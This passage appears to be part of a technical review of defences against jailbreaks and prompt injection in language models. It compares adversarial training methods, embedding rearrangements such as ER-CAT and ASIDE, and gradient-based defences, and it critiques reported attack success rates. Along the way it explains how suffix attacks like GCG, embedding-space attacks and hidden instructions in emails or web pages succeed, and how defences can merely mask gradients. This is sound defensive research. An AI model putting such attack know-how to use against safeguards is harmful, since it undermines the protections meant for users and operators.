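Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) combined shifted embeddings with real jailbreak prompts in *MixAT*. They argue that each kind of training is too narrow by itself. Real prompts are slow to produce, so a model sees too few of them, while shifted embeddings are quick to produce but miss much of what attackers do. CAT's results against PAIR fit this diagnosis. If a rewritten request lies outside the radius around the original, the developer can start from the rewritten version and shift its embeddings. They conclude that the mixture is significantly more robust than earlier methods across a wide range of attacks.

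### Changing how the model reads a request

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, argue that most safety training changes how a model responds to a harmful request but barely changes how it represents the request internally. In their view, such training redirects the model only at the last moment, and an attacker can find a way around it. Their method, LIRA, tries to change the internal representation instead.

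The method starts with a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The defenders then build a bypass into the same request so that the model complies. They train the model to respond to this second request as it originally responded to the first. During this training, they block the gradients that come directly from processing the response, so the training can only change how the model processes the request.

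An extended version, AdLIRA, adds an attacker that has no perturbation radius. The first third of the model's layers acts as the attacker, and the middle third acts as the defender. Training alternates between the two. The defending layers learn to turn harmful requests into harmless-looking internal vectors, then the attacking layers learn to produce new vectors that bring the harmful answers back. Easley and Farquhar prefer this to a fixed radius because the dangerous vectors are not guaranteed to all lie within a given distance of the ordinary ones.

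On Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA reduced the success rate of PEZ, a token attack, from 57.1% to 1.5% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence that pushes the internal vectors of harmful requests away from their original directions, left it at 22.2%. The abstract claims that AdLIRA blocks over 99% of PEZ attacks, slightly more than the 1.5% figure implies. Human raters judged the replies without knowing which model had written them, a stricter check than most studies use. However, PEZ is a weak attack to test against, since it did far worse than GCG in Zou and colleagues' comparison. The training and test requests also came from a random split of the same collection.

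The embedding-space results are harder to interpret. AdLIRA cut the success rate from 95.3% to 49.2% on Gemma 2 9B and from 93.8% to 28.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, but Easley and Farquhar explain in an appendix that they had to restrict the attacker to get these numbers. Without the restriction, embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own.

The restriction set every very small entry in the attacker's gradient to zero, which could make a defence look robust even if it only made the gradients smaller. More entries would fall below the cut-off and the attack would fail more often, although every harmful input would still exist. That would be gradient masking, caused partly by the test itself. AdLIRA may well do more than shrink gradients, but a success rate measured under this rule can't show whether it does. Comparing the size of the gradients before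 and after training would help distinguish masking from real robustness.

CAT limits how far embeddings can be shifted, but Easley and Farquhar set no limit. They found that successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the embeddings' length and direction, which left little room for a limit. An embedding shifted at right angles by a tenth of its length still has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so these attacks may lie inside the radius on which CAT trains. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT models resist shifts within that radius better than the original models do. A CAT model would have been the natural model to test this attack on, but the comparison covers only circuit breakers, a simpler kind of fine-tuning and the models' original safety training.

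### A cheaper defence for classifiers

The main aim of He and colleagues was to make latent adversarial training cheaper. They freeze the model and insert a small module at one layer, which acts on the hidden vector h of a token as follows:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The rows of R are a few orthogonal directions. The module replaces the components of h along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training adjusts only R, W and b, which make up about 0.01% of the model's parameters.

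A classifier reads its verdict from the last token, so it might seem enough to repair that one. He and colleagues prove that in general it isn't. In the next layer, the attention mechanism builds the last token's new vector from a weighted sum over all the tokens. If an attack has shifted an earlier token t by Δ_t, the sum still contains

$$\sum_{t<T}\alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\,\Delta_t$$

where α is the weight that the last token T gives to token t and W_V is a matrix of the attention mechanism. Their proof shows that the error in the last token is at least as large as this sum, minus allowances for an imperfect repair and for changes in the attention weights. (If those allowances are large, the bound guarantees nothing.) The experiment agrees with the proof. On the small Pythia model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module repaired only the last token and 26% when it repaired the last 20.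 Placing the module near the end of the model also worked badly, probably because the disturbance had already spread by then.

The repair is suited to attacks that add text at the end. The guarantee for the wider window holds only if every attacked token lies inside it, but an attacker can usually put text anywhere. He et al. report that the window still helps somewhat against text placed elsewhere.

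They also save computation by searching for the harmful shifts on a pruned copy of the model. Removing the 25% of neurons that mattered least to the loss cut the computation per training step by a fifth and raised GCG's success on Pythia from 26% to 33%. When they removed 25% at random instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, almost as often as against an undefended model. Training therefore seems to require shifts that are effective against the full model. Xhonneux and colleagues succeeded with a crude single-step search, but it used the full model's gradients. Shifts found on a badly damaged copy hardly disturb the full model, so it learns nothing from them.

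Together, the two savings cut computation per step by 16% to 41% compared with latent adversarial training, depending on the model, but the defence was weaker. On Qwen2.5-3B, suffixes made by repeatedly drawing random tokens succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for GCG. After CAT, random suffixes succeeded only 3% of the time.

Random suffixes also fooled the undefended classifiers 73% to 98% of the time. On chat models, Ciosek and colleagues found that random text succeeded on 1% to 8% of requests, though without repeated draws. Changing a classifier's verdict on a film review seems far easier than overcoming a chat model's trained refusal, and a defence that corrects misclassified reviews may do little to prevent failed refusals.

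### The results side by side

In the table, usefulness means something different for each paper. For Xhonneux and colleagues, it is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. For Easley and Farquhar, it is the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For He and colleagues, it is accuracy on ordinary film reviews.

| Study | Training | Model | Attack | Undefended | Defended | Usefulness |
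|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | CAT | Gemma 2B | GCG | 70% | 5% | 100% → 100% |
| | | | PAIR | 27.5% | 15% | |
| | CAT | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | GCG | 25% | 5% | 97.5% → 65% |
| | | | PAIR | 40% | 40% | |
| | CAPO | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | GCG | 25% | 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| | | | PAIR | 40% | 0% | |
| | CAT | Mistral-7B | GCG | 87.5% | 17.5% | 100% → 100% |
| | | | PAIR | 90% | 77.5% | |
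| | CAPO | Mistral-7B | GCG | 87.5% | 20% | 100% → 64% |
| | | | PAIR | 90% | 7.5% | |
| | CAT | Zephyr-7B | GCG | 75% | 5% | 100% → 97.5% |
| | | | PAIR | 87.5% | 10% | |
| | CAT | Llama-2-7B | GCG | 42.5% | 5% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Easley and Farquhar | AdLIRA | Gemma 2 9B | PEZ | 57.1% | 1.5% | −0.2 points |
| | | | Embedding-space, restricted | 95.3% | 49.2% | |
| | AdLIRA | Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding-space, restricted | 93.8% | 28.1% | +2.2 points |
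| He and colleagues | Latent | Llama-3.1-8B classifier | GCG | 97% | 2% | 98% → 95% |
| | CAT | Llama-3.1-8B classifier | GCG | 97% | 8% | 98% → 98% |
| | Low-rank | Llama-3.1-8B classifier | GCG | 97% | 15% | 98% → 98% |
| | Latent | Qwen2.5-3B classifier | GCG | 99% | 10% | 100% → 95% |
| | CAT | Qwen2.5-3B classifier | GCG | 99% | 35% | 100% → 97% |
| | Low-rank | Qwen2.5-3B classifier | GCG | 99% | 26% | 100% → 98% |

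Results can be compared fairly only within a study. Xhonneux and colleagues used one judge, one set of requests and one set-up for each attack, so their figures for CAT, CAPO and the original models can be compared. They used the same judge to compare CAT with R2D2, but the R2D2 model was trained from Mistral's base model and the CAT model from Zephyr. In Easley and Farquhar's study, human raters judged the PEZ attack and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the embedding-space attack, so only rates for the same attack are comparable. He and colleagues needed no judge, because a label is either right or wrong, and they ran the same attacks on every defence. No judge or attack budget is common to all three studies, so the table can't show whether AdLIRA is better than CAT, or whether the ranking among classifiers would hold for chat models.

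No model in the table has more than nine billion parameters, and the newest ones date from 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train models of 70 billion parameters or more. Dékány and colleagues state that mixed training scales to large models, which is the most relevant claim for protecting bigger systems. The chat models in the table also answer directly, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. CAT trains a model to begin a refusal immediately after the request, and these experiments do not test whether the model would still refuse after a long stretch of reasoning.

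## Experiments that change the arrangement of embeddings

CAT makes a model tolerate small shifts around its existing embeddings. A developer could also rearrange the embeddings, which researchers tried with text classifiers before chatbots were common. In the attacks they studied, an attacker swapped words in a film review for synonyms until the classifier changed its prediction. One defense was to train synonyms to have nearby embeddings, or to give a whole group of synonyms the same embedding. If two words share an embedding, the step e_v − e_i is zero, so swapping them can't change the loss.

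Giving synonyms similar vectors works because the defender can list the permitted swaps in advance. It also does little harm, because a review should get the same label whichever synonym it uses. Neither reason applies to a GCG suffix, where any token may go in any position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and a model that gave all tokens similar vectors couldn't distinguish one text from another. A defence for chat models has to keep the tokens distinct and rely on some broader property of how their embeddings are arranged.

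### A penalty on uneven singular values

Fu and Wang chose the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, which their theorem for a simplified transformer links to robustness. Their method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training), adds a penalty to the CAT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}(\alpha)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

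Here σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values, σ̄ is their mean, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the matrix stretches space equally in every direction.

They trained six open chat models with CAT and with ER-CAT for 60 steps each, adjusting the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers. ER-CAT's penalty added 1.5 to 3.5 minutes to runs that otherwise took at most 17 minutes. They then tested the models with six attacks on 100 harmful requests, sampling five replies to each attacked prompt. Four of the attacks add a suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN (not the genetic algorithm of the same name). The other two are DeepInception, which uses a fixed role-play, and PAIR.

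To measure usefulness, Fu and Wang had a large Llama model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, corrected for answer length. Each cell in the table gives the figures for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order. The middle column is a plain average of the six success rates.

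| Model | GCG success (%) | Average of six attacks (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 60.1 / 7.6 / 10.9 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 59.8 / 4.9 / 5.8 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 21.2 / 12.4 / 5.7 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 20.5 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 53.8 / 12.5 / 9.0 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
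| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.7 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Across all models and attacks, the average attack success rate was 39.5% for the original models, 7.6% after CAT and 6.7% after ER-CAT. ER-CAT's small advantage comes entirely from Llama-2. On the other five models, CAT averaged 6.7% and ER-CAT 6.9%.

Fu and Wang argue that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT. Vicuna and Mistral were much more useful with ER-CAT and nearly as robust, though PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-2 and Qwen were more robust and nearly as useful. Fu and Wang say little about the other two models, which don't fit the claim. Llama-3.1's win rate fell a further 16 points and it was no more robust on average, while Gemma hardly changed.

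Neither method stops a persistent attacker. If one harmful reply in five is enough to count as a success, GCG still succeeded on 34% of requests against the ER-CAT version of Vicuna and 40% against the ER-CAT version of Gemma.

### Geometry, or a different balance?

Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang set α, the weight on harmful requests, to 0.1 for ER-CAT, compared with 0.5 for CAT. One would expect the lower α alone to make a model more useful and easier to break, and ER-CAT had both effects on Vicuna and Mistral relative to CAT. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is CAT with α at 0.1 and no penalty.

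Changing other training settings can produce effects of this size. Fu and Wang relaxed CAT's loss thresholds because the original ones made the models less useful. This raised CAT's win rate on Vicuna from 23.6% to 36.7% without adding a penalty on the embeddings. CAT is also an easy baseline to beat on Mistral, where its win rate is 15.8%.

The Llama-2 results are the best evidence that the penalty helps. ER-CAT did better than CAT against all six attacks and lost less than two points of win rate. Its lower weight on harmful requests (α) can't easily explain that. But the CAT run may have been a poor one, since GCQ succeeded more often against the CAT-trained Llama-2 (8.0%) than against the original model (5.6%).

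The tests with different values of β don't support the geometric explanation. Fu and Wang trained Vicuna and Qwen with six values between 0.2 and 1.0. If evening out the singular values made a model robust, a stronger penalty should have had a larger effect, at least up to a point, but they found no such trend. With the weakest penalty, Vicuna already had a win rate of 59.0% and a GCG success rate of 13.8%, so most of its gain in usefulness over CAT didn't require a stronger one.

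The six Vicuna runs do follow a pattern, but β doesn't explain it. Arranged by win rate, from 57.2% to 70.3%, they are also in exact order of GCG success, from 12.0% to 30.0%. The corresponding values of β are 0.4, 0.2, 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The runs seem to have landed at different points on a trade-off between refusing and being useful, largely by chance. The single run at β = 0.6 was almost twice as easy to break as those at 0.5 and 0.8, a bigger gap than any between CAT and ER-CAT under GCG in the main results. Without repeated runs, differences of a few points mean little. (For Qwen at β = 0.5, the paper even gives two figures for BEAST, 15.4% in the main results and 10.4% in this test.)

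Fu and Wang suspect that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels out changes in β because it rescales gradients. That could happen if the penalty already dominated the updates to the embedding layer at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty would then barely change the direction of the updates, and AdamW would keep their size about the same. But in that case CAT would have little effect on the embeddings, and most of the robustness would have to come from the attention layers. Running CAT with the embedding layer frozen would test this.

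They also varied the perturbation radius from 0 to 0.1. On Vicuna, CAT's usefulness fell quickly as the radius grew, while ER-CAT's fell less, and the two methods were similarly robust. On Qwen, ER-CAT was less sensitive to the radius and usually more robust at radii above 0.02. The lower α could again explain at least the first result, because a larger radius does less damage to usefulness if the perturbed requests are weighted less.

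ER-CAT did change the singular values as intended. On every model, it lowered the largest, raised the smallest and reduced their standard deviation compared with CAT, while the mean changed by less than 2%. Fu and Wang concede that the reduction may be too small. They don't report whether the models whose singular values changed most also gained most, which would have been a more direct test of the theory.

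Even if the penalty does help, it might work by changing the scale of the embeddings. The singular values fix the total squared length of all the embeddings:

$$\sum_{v}\lVert e_v\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2=d\,\big(\bar\sigma^2+\operatorname{Var}(\sigma)\big)$$

If the variance falls and the mean stays the same, the embeddings become shorter on average. Fu and Wang kept the radius fixed at 0.05, so the same shift would be slightly larger relative to the embeddings. ER-CAT might then be equivalent to CAT with a slightly larger radius. This effect is probably small, because the singular values changed so little, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of making the singular values more even, as the theory recommends.

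### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

Another rearrangement gives each token two embeddings, and the token's role determines which one the model receives. This is a defence against prompt injection, a different harm from a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and a model that was only supposed to summarise the text obeys it. The hidden instruction need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the company running the service.

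Standard models give a word the same embedding whether it appears in a command or a document, so they have to work out its role from context. Instructional segment embeddings (ISE; Wu and colleagues, 2024) add a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It takes the coordinates two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The dot product of (a, b) and (−b, a) is −ab + ab = 0, so each token's data embedding is at right angles to its instruction embedding. The rotation also leaves the embedding's length unchanged.

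The rotation also leaves the distances between data tokens and all the singular values unchanged, so ER-CAT's penalty would be the same for a rotated embedding matrix as for the original. ASIDE depends on how the two sets of embeddings lie relative to each other.

The software around the model assigns the roles, for instance by marking every incoming email as data, so an attacker who writes an email can't change its role by imitating the markers that separate instructions from data. However, ASIDE requires software that knows the roles in advance. Zverev and colleagues leave general chatbots, where the model would have to infer the roles, to future work.

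The researchers trained six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with ISE and with a standard design that marks the roles with special tokens and an explanatory prompt. The table gives the average success rate of injections across the six models.

| Benchmark | Type | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
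|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | Indirect | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | Indirect | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | Indirect | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | Indirect | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | Direct | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | Direct | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Purple | Direct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | Direct | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

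ASIDE helped most against instructions hidden in ordinary text, and this result held for all six models. Some of the other results varied widely between models. On the out-of-distribution StruQ test, almost all of the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged 50.2% with the standard design and 49.4% with ASIDE. ISE did little on average, although these figures come from the developers of a rival method.

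Zverev and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the ER-CAT experiments lack. They gave a trained ASIDE model 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data, and switched the hidden instruction's tokens from data embeddings to instruction embeddings. The text and the model stayed the same, but the model carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often, so the embeddings cause at least part of the protection.

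Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest why rotation works better than an added vector. With either method, a linear classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of the standard design with ISE but remained the highest with ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues also trained a classifier to find a direction in the hidden states that indicates an instruction. In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in hidden instructions activated that direction, compared with 15% in the ASIDE model.

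These benchmarks use injections collected beforehand, so they don't show how ASIDE would fare against a search that follows the defended model's gradients. The rotation itself wouldn't hinder one. If g is the gradient at the rotated embedding, the linear token score for swapping one data token for another is

$$s_v=-g\cdot R(e_v-e_i)=-(R^\top g)\cdot(e_v-e_i)$$

An attacker with the weights can still rank the whole vocabulary by rotating the gradient back, which standard software does automatically. Any resistance would have to come from what the model has learned to do with data embeddings. However, the attacker cannot give any token in the data an instruction embedding. An optimised attack could test whether some string of data tokens could have the same effect.

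ASIDE's results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. A user's harmful request is normally an instruction, so the model would receive both the request and any suffix with unrotated embeddings. The models in these experiments also had no refusal training for a jailbreak to overcome.

### Geometry in the hidden states

A token's input embedding is the same wherever the token appears, but its hidden state also reflects the surrounding text. Hidden states can therefore separate harmful from harmless text in a way that individual token embeddings can't. Some work on "embedding geometry" is actually about hidden states, including GRACE, a method that Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*.

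Khanna and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed because the model represents the resulting answers much like safe ones. GRACE compares three kinds of text: safe answers, openly unsafe ones and answers to jailbreaks. For each text, it takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, h̃ = Σ w_l h⁽ˡ⁾, and learns the weights w_l. Apart from the weights on its terms, the geometric part of the loss is

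$$\max(0,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_u\rVert)+\max(0,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_j\rVert)+\max(0,\lVert\tilde h_u-\tilde h_j\rVert-\delta)$$

where s, u and j stand for safe, unsafe and jailbreak. The first two terms push safe answers at least a distance M from the others, and the last pulls unsafe and jailbreak answers to within δ of each other. A further term trains the system to prefer safe answers. In a model with 30 layers, the learned weights were largest for layers 12 to 20.

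In GRACE, Khanna and colleagues freeze the model and train only the layer weights and an "alignment head", which replaces or supplements the part that turns hidden states into output. The hidden states for a given text are therefore identical before and after training, which contradicts their claim that GRACE reshapes the model's internal geometry. The geometric loss can only affect which layers are averaged, so the clusters move apart because the average changes. If GRACE makes a model safer, the improvement must come from the new head, and the geometric terms contribute only by determining which layers it reads.

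The clusters may not represent safety either. The safe examples come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, the unsafe ones from a collection of toxic text, and the jailbreaks from the team's own benchmark, ALKALI. An exam question differs from a jailbreak in subject, style and format as well as in safety. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that the separate sources may introduce confounding signals. Comparing refusals with compliant answers to the same harmful requests would remove most of these signals.

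They claim that GRACE reduces attack success by 35% to 39%, but they describe the figure inconsistently. In one passage they call it an absolute reduction compared with other training methods, while the main results chart shows relative reductions from each model's earlier rate. The appendix outline gives a figure of up to 30%. For Llama-3 8B, which started at 67.4%, a relative reduction of 35% to 39% would bring the attack success rate down to between 41% and 44%, and an absolute reduction would bring it down to between 28% and 32%. The relative reading fits better with their statement that GRACE is six to eight times as effective as direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer to another. That method cut Llama-3's rate from 67.4% to 63.8%, a relative reduction of about 5%.

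Either way, the result is weak evidence about token attacks. ALKALI consists of 9,000 prompts based on earlier papers, and more than a third of the prompts test for degraded performance instead of harmful answers. The sources for its "optimisation-based" jailbreaks include methods in which a language model rewrites the request, as PAIR does. Khanna and colleagues also say they didn't test instruction following, so some of the reduction may come from the model refusing more often.

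### An index of vulnerability

The same team proposes an index, AVQI, that rates a model's vulnerability from the positions of the three clusters. For each pair, it divides the distance between the clusters' centres by the sum of their average spreads. Call this ratio S. It also uses the Dunn index D, the smallest distance between any two centres divided by the diameter of the widest cluster. The raw score is

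$$\text{AVQI}=\frac12\left(\frac1{S_{s,u}}+\frac1{S_{s,j}}\right)+\frac1D$$

and a lower score is supposed to mean a safer model. The index can't serve as an independent check on GRACE, because GRACE trains directly for the larger distances that S rewards. A better score after training would mainly confirm that the training worked on its own terms.

GRACE and AVQI conflict in one respect. GRACE pulls unsafe and jailbreak answers together, but D depends on the closest pair of clusters, even when that pair is these two. If GRACE succeeded perfectly and their centres coincided, D would be zero and AVQI infinite, which is the worst possible score.

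The published values of S don't match the formula. Before GRACE, the centres of the safe and unsafe clusters were 5.16 apart, and the paper gives S as 0.31. The safe and jailbreak centres were only 0.57 apart, yet S is 2.51. These values would make sense if S had been calculated as spread divided by distance instead of the reverse, since the two combined spreads would then be a plausible 1.6 and 1.4. The Davies–Bouldin score, a common measure of clustering, also divides spread by distance, and it shares the abbreviation "DBS" that the paper uses for S. If the inverted values also went into AVQI, well-separated clusters would have raised the score instead of lowering it.

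Khanna and colleagues rank 21 models by AVQI, with GPT-4 among the least vulnerable and GPT-3.5 among the most. Calculating AVQI requires hidden states, which OpenAI doesn't provide to outside users, and the team doesn't explain in the main text how it obtained them.

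## Experiments that change or monitor input gradients

Rearranging the embeddings changes one factor in the linear token score, −g·(e_v − e_i). A developer could instead leave the embeddings unchanged and train the model to change the other factor, the gradient g. However, "aligning gradients with embeddings" has no settled meaning as a defence, and some of the possible meanings conflict.

### What alignment could mean

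A defender might want the downhill direction to align poorly with the tokens that help an attacker, as in the second of the three proposals. This is gradient masking unless the training also removes the harmful strings.

A defender might instead want small gradients and a loss with little curvature. If the slope changes no faster than K, moving one embedding by at most ε can lower the attacker's loss by at most

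$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert+\tfrac{K}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

This limits the damage from small shifts of the kind CAT trains on. It guarantees much less against token swaps, which are long steps.

A defender might instead want gradients that follow meaning, so that the downhill direction points to tokens a reader would recognise as relevant. Robust image classifiers have gradients roughly like this. Such gradients give an attacker better information, so the model is safe only if no token change available to the attacker does much harm. Training for them would push the model in the opposite direction from training it to mislead the attacker's search.

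Rescaling the embeddings can change both alignment and gradient size even if the rest of the network undoes the change, so neither reliably measures a defense's success. In the introduction's invented example, stretching the second coordinate of every embedding tenfold changes candidate A's step from (3, 4) to (3, 40) and lowers its alignment from 0.6 to 0.07. This would mislead only an attack that ranks tokens by alignment, and the attacker could undo the stretch. Doubling every embedding halves the gradient without making the model safer.

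No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to change its gradient-embedding alignment and then measured jailbreak success. The nearest work uses image classifiers, text classifiers and one very small language model, and none of it can substitute for that experiment.

### Gradients of robust image classifiers

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2018) trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The classifiers resisted adversarial images made to fool other models. Misleading gradients can't easily explain this resistance, because the attacker didn't use the penalised classifiers' gradients.

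*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proposed a different penalty, GradAlign, which penalizes a model when its gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy differ. It is meant to make adversarial training work with a one-step search for the most harmful shift. Such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model still resists the one-step attack but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. A one-step search finds a harmful shift only if the gradient stays about the same along the step, so GradAlign makes the gradient a more accurate guide for both the defender and an attacker. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting and made models more robust than other fast methods did, but it slowed training because it requires differentiating the gradient itself (double backpropagation).

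The idea that robust models have meaningful gradients comes from experiments with images. If one changes an image step by step to raise an ordinary classifier's score for "dog", the result is usually a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained classifier, the image starts to look like a dog. Gradients that produce such recognizable changes are called perceptually aligned. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, so they may be a by-product of robustness in general.

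Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. The classifiers became significantly more robust across several datasets and model designs, and better alignment went with more robustness. This suggests that aligned gradients are not only a by-product of robustness. However, they don't guarantee it, since *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes classifiers that had aligned gradients but weren't very robust, because their adversarial training had used only tiny changes to the input.

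*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) could reconcile these results by attributing aligned gradients to robustness against changes that make an image unrealistic. A classifier that ignores such changes has gradients that mostly point towards other realistic images. The paper distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so more robustness won't necessarily improve the gradients.

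It is unclear how much of this applies to tokens. Changing an image's pixels slightly produces another image, but changing a token's embedding slightly usually produces a vector that matches no token. A person can also see whether an image looks more like a dog, but there is no similarly obvious way to interpret the thousands of coordinates in an embedding gradient.

### When gradients only hide the problem

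In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang and colleagues showed that a text model's gradients are easy to make misleading. They trained a "facade" classifier whose gradients point to irrelevant words, such as the first word or common words like "the", and merged it with an ordinary model. The merged model made similar predictions to the original, but the facade dominated its gradients. This made HotFlip, one of the methods GCG builds on, much less effective.

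They meant this as a warning to people who use gradients to explain a model's decisions. As a defence, it would only mask the gradients. Most adversarial inputs found by searching on the original model should also fool the merged model, because the two models make nearly the same predictions.

Developers of image defences often masked gradients unintentionally. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on masked gradients. Some included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, while others added randomness or ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues replaced the problematic steps with smooth approximations or averaged the gradient over the randomness. They broke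 six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

They also listed signs of masking. The right-hand column of the table adapts each one to language models.

| Sign in image classifiers | What to check in a language model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | Does a longer search do worse than a short one? |
| Attacks without gradients beat those with gradients | Does a gradient-free search over the same tokens beat GCG, or do strings found on the original model work better? |
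| Attacks with no limit on distance sometimes fail | Does an unrestricted embedding-space attack fail? |
| Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradients miss | Do random tokens do better than GCG with the same number of loss checks? |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Does a larger radius or a longer suffix fail to help? |

CAT passes the test in the third row, since Xhonneux and colleagues' unrestricted attack broke every model. The low-rank defence for film-review classifiers does worse on the fourth, because repeated random suffixes beat GCG on Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the protection that He and colleagues measured with GCG may therefore be masking. (The comparison is only suggestive, because the two attacks may have had different budgets.)

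The second row must be interpreted carefully for chat models. PAIR easily beats GCG on several CAT models, but PAIR rewrites the whole request, so it may find weaknesses that no suffix search could reach. A fair check must let both attacks change the same tokens. It must also include the original model, because undefended models can show the signs too. On the undefended Qwen2.5-3B, for example, Ciosek and colleagues' one-step attack did better with a rough prediction of the gradient than with the exact gradient.

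### A story model trained on its own gradients

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, come closest to training a language model for gradient-embedding alignment. They began with a text classifier that reads a hidden vector from a frozen model, and trained its gradient to point from one example towards others of the same class. Its accuracy under attack improved in all five test settings, rising from 36.5% to 48.1% in one. One of the attacks, Square, searches without gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But training the gradient to reproduce the input made the classifier less robust than the baseline.

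They then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models have three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Besides predicting the next token, each model had to let its input gradients reveal the tokens of the text. The guess for position i comes from

$$z_i=W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\phi_i),\qquad \phi_i=g_i\ \text{ or }\ \phi_i=e_i-g_i$$

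where W is the embedding matrix and z_i gives every token a score. Gabrielli and colleagues call the first option "value" and the second "direction". They also varied which tokens the gradients had to reveal: every token from its own gradient ("identity"), tokens hidden behind a placeholder ("BERT-like"), or just the first token.

They ran GCG on each model to find gibberish that produces the same continuation as the original story text. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

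| Tokens to reveal | Gradient used as | GCG success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| Identity | Value | 88.1% | 5.07 |
| BERT-like | Value | 0.8% | 5.79 |
| First token | Value | 85.0% | 8.41 |
| Identity | Direction | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| BERT-like | Direction | 85.5% | 5.42 |
| First token | Direction | 89.3% | 6.82 |

Five of the six variants helped a little, and one stopped GCG almost completely. Gabrielli and colleagues retrained that variant from scratch and got the same result. They think this may be a sign of real robustness, at least against gradient attacks, but say it needs deeper investigation.

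The formula suggests a less favourable explanation. In the value version, training rewards a large product of g_i with the embedding of the hidden token, which is the token that fits the text. Because g points in the direction of increasing loss, the best-fitting token will have the lowest linear token score, −g·e_v, if training works, and GCG's shortlist will tend to leave out the most useful tokens. In the direction version, training makes the direction of decreasing loss point to the fitting token, and GCG succeeded 85.5% of the time against the corresponding model. The identity variant differs because its gradient only has to reveal the token already present, which gives little information about the best replacement.

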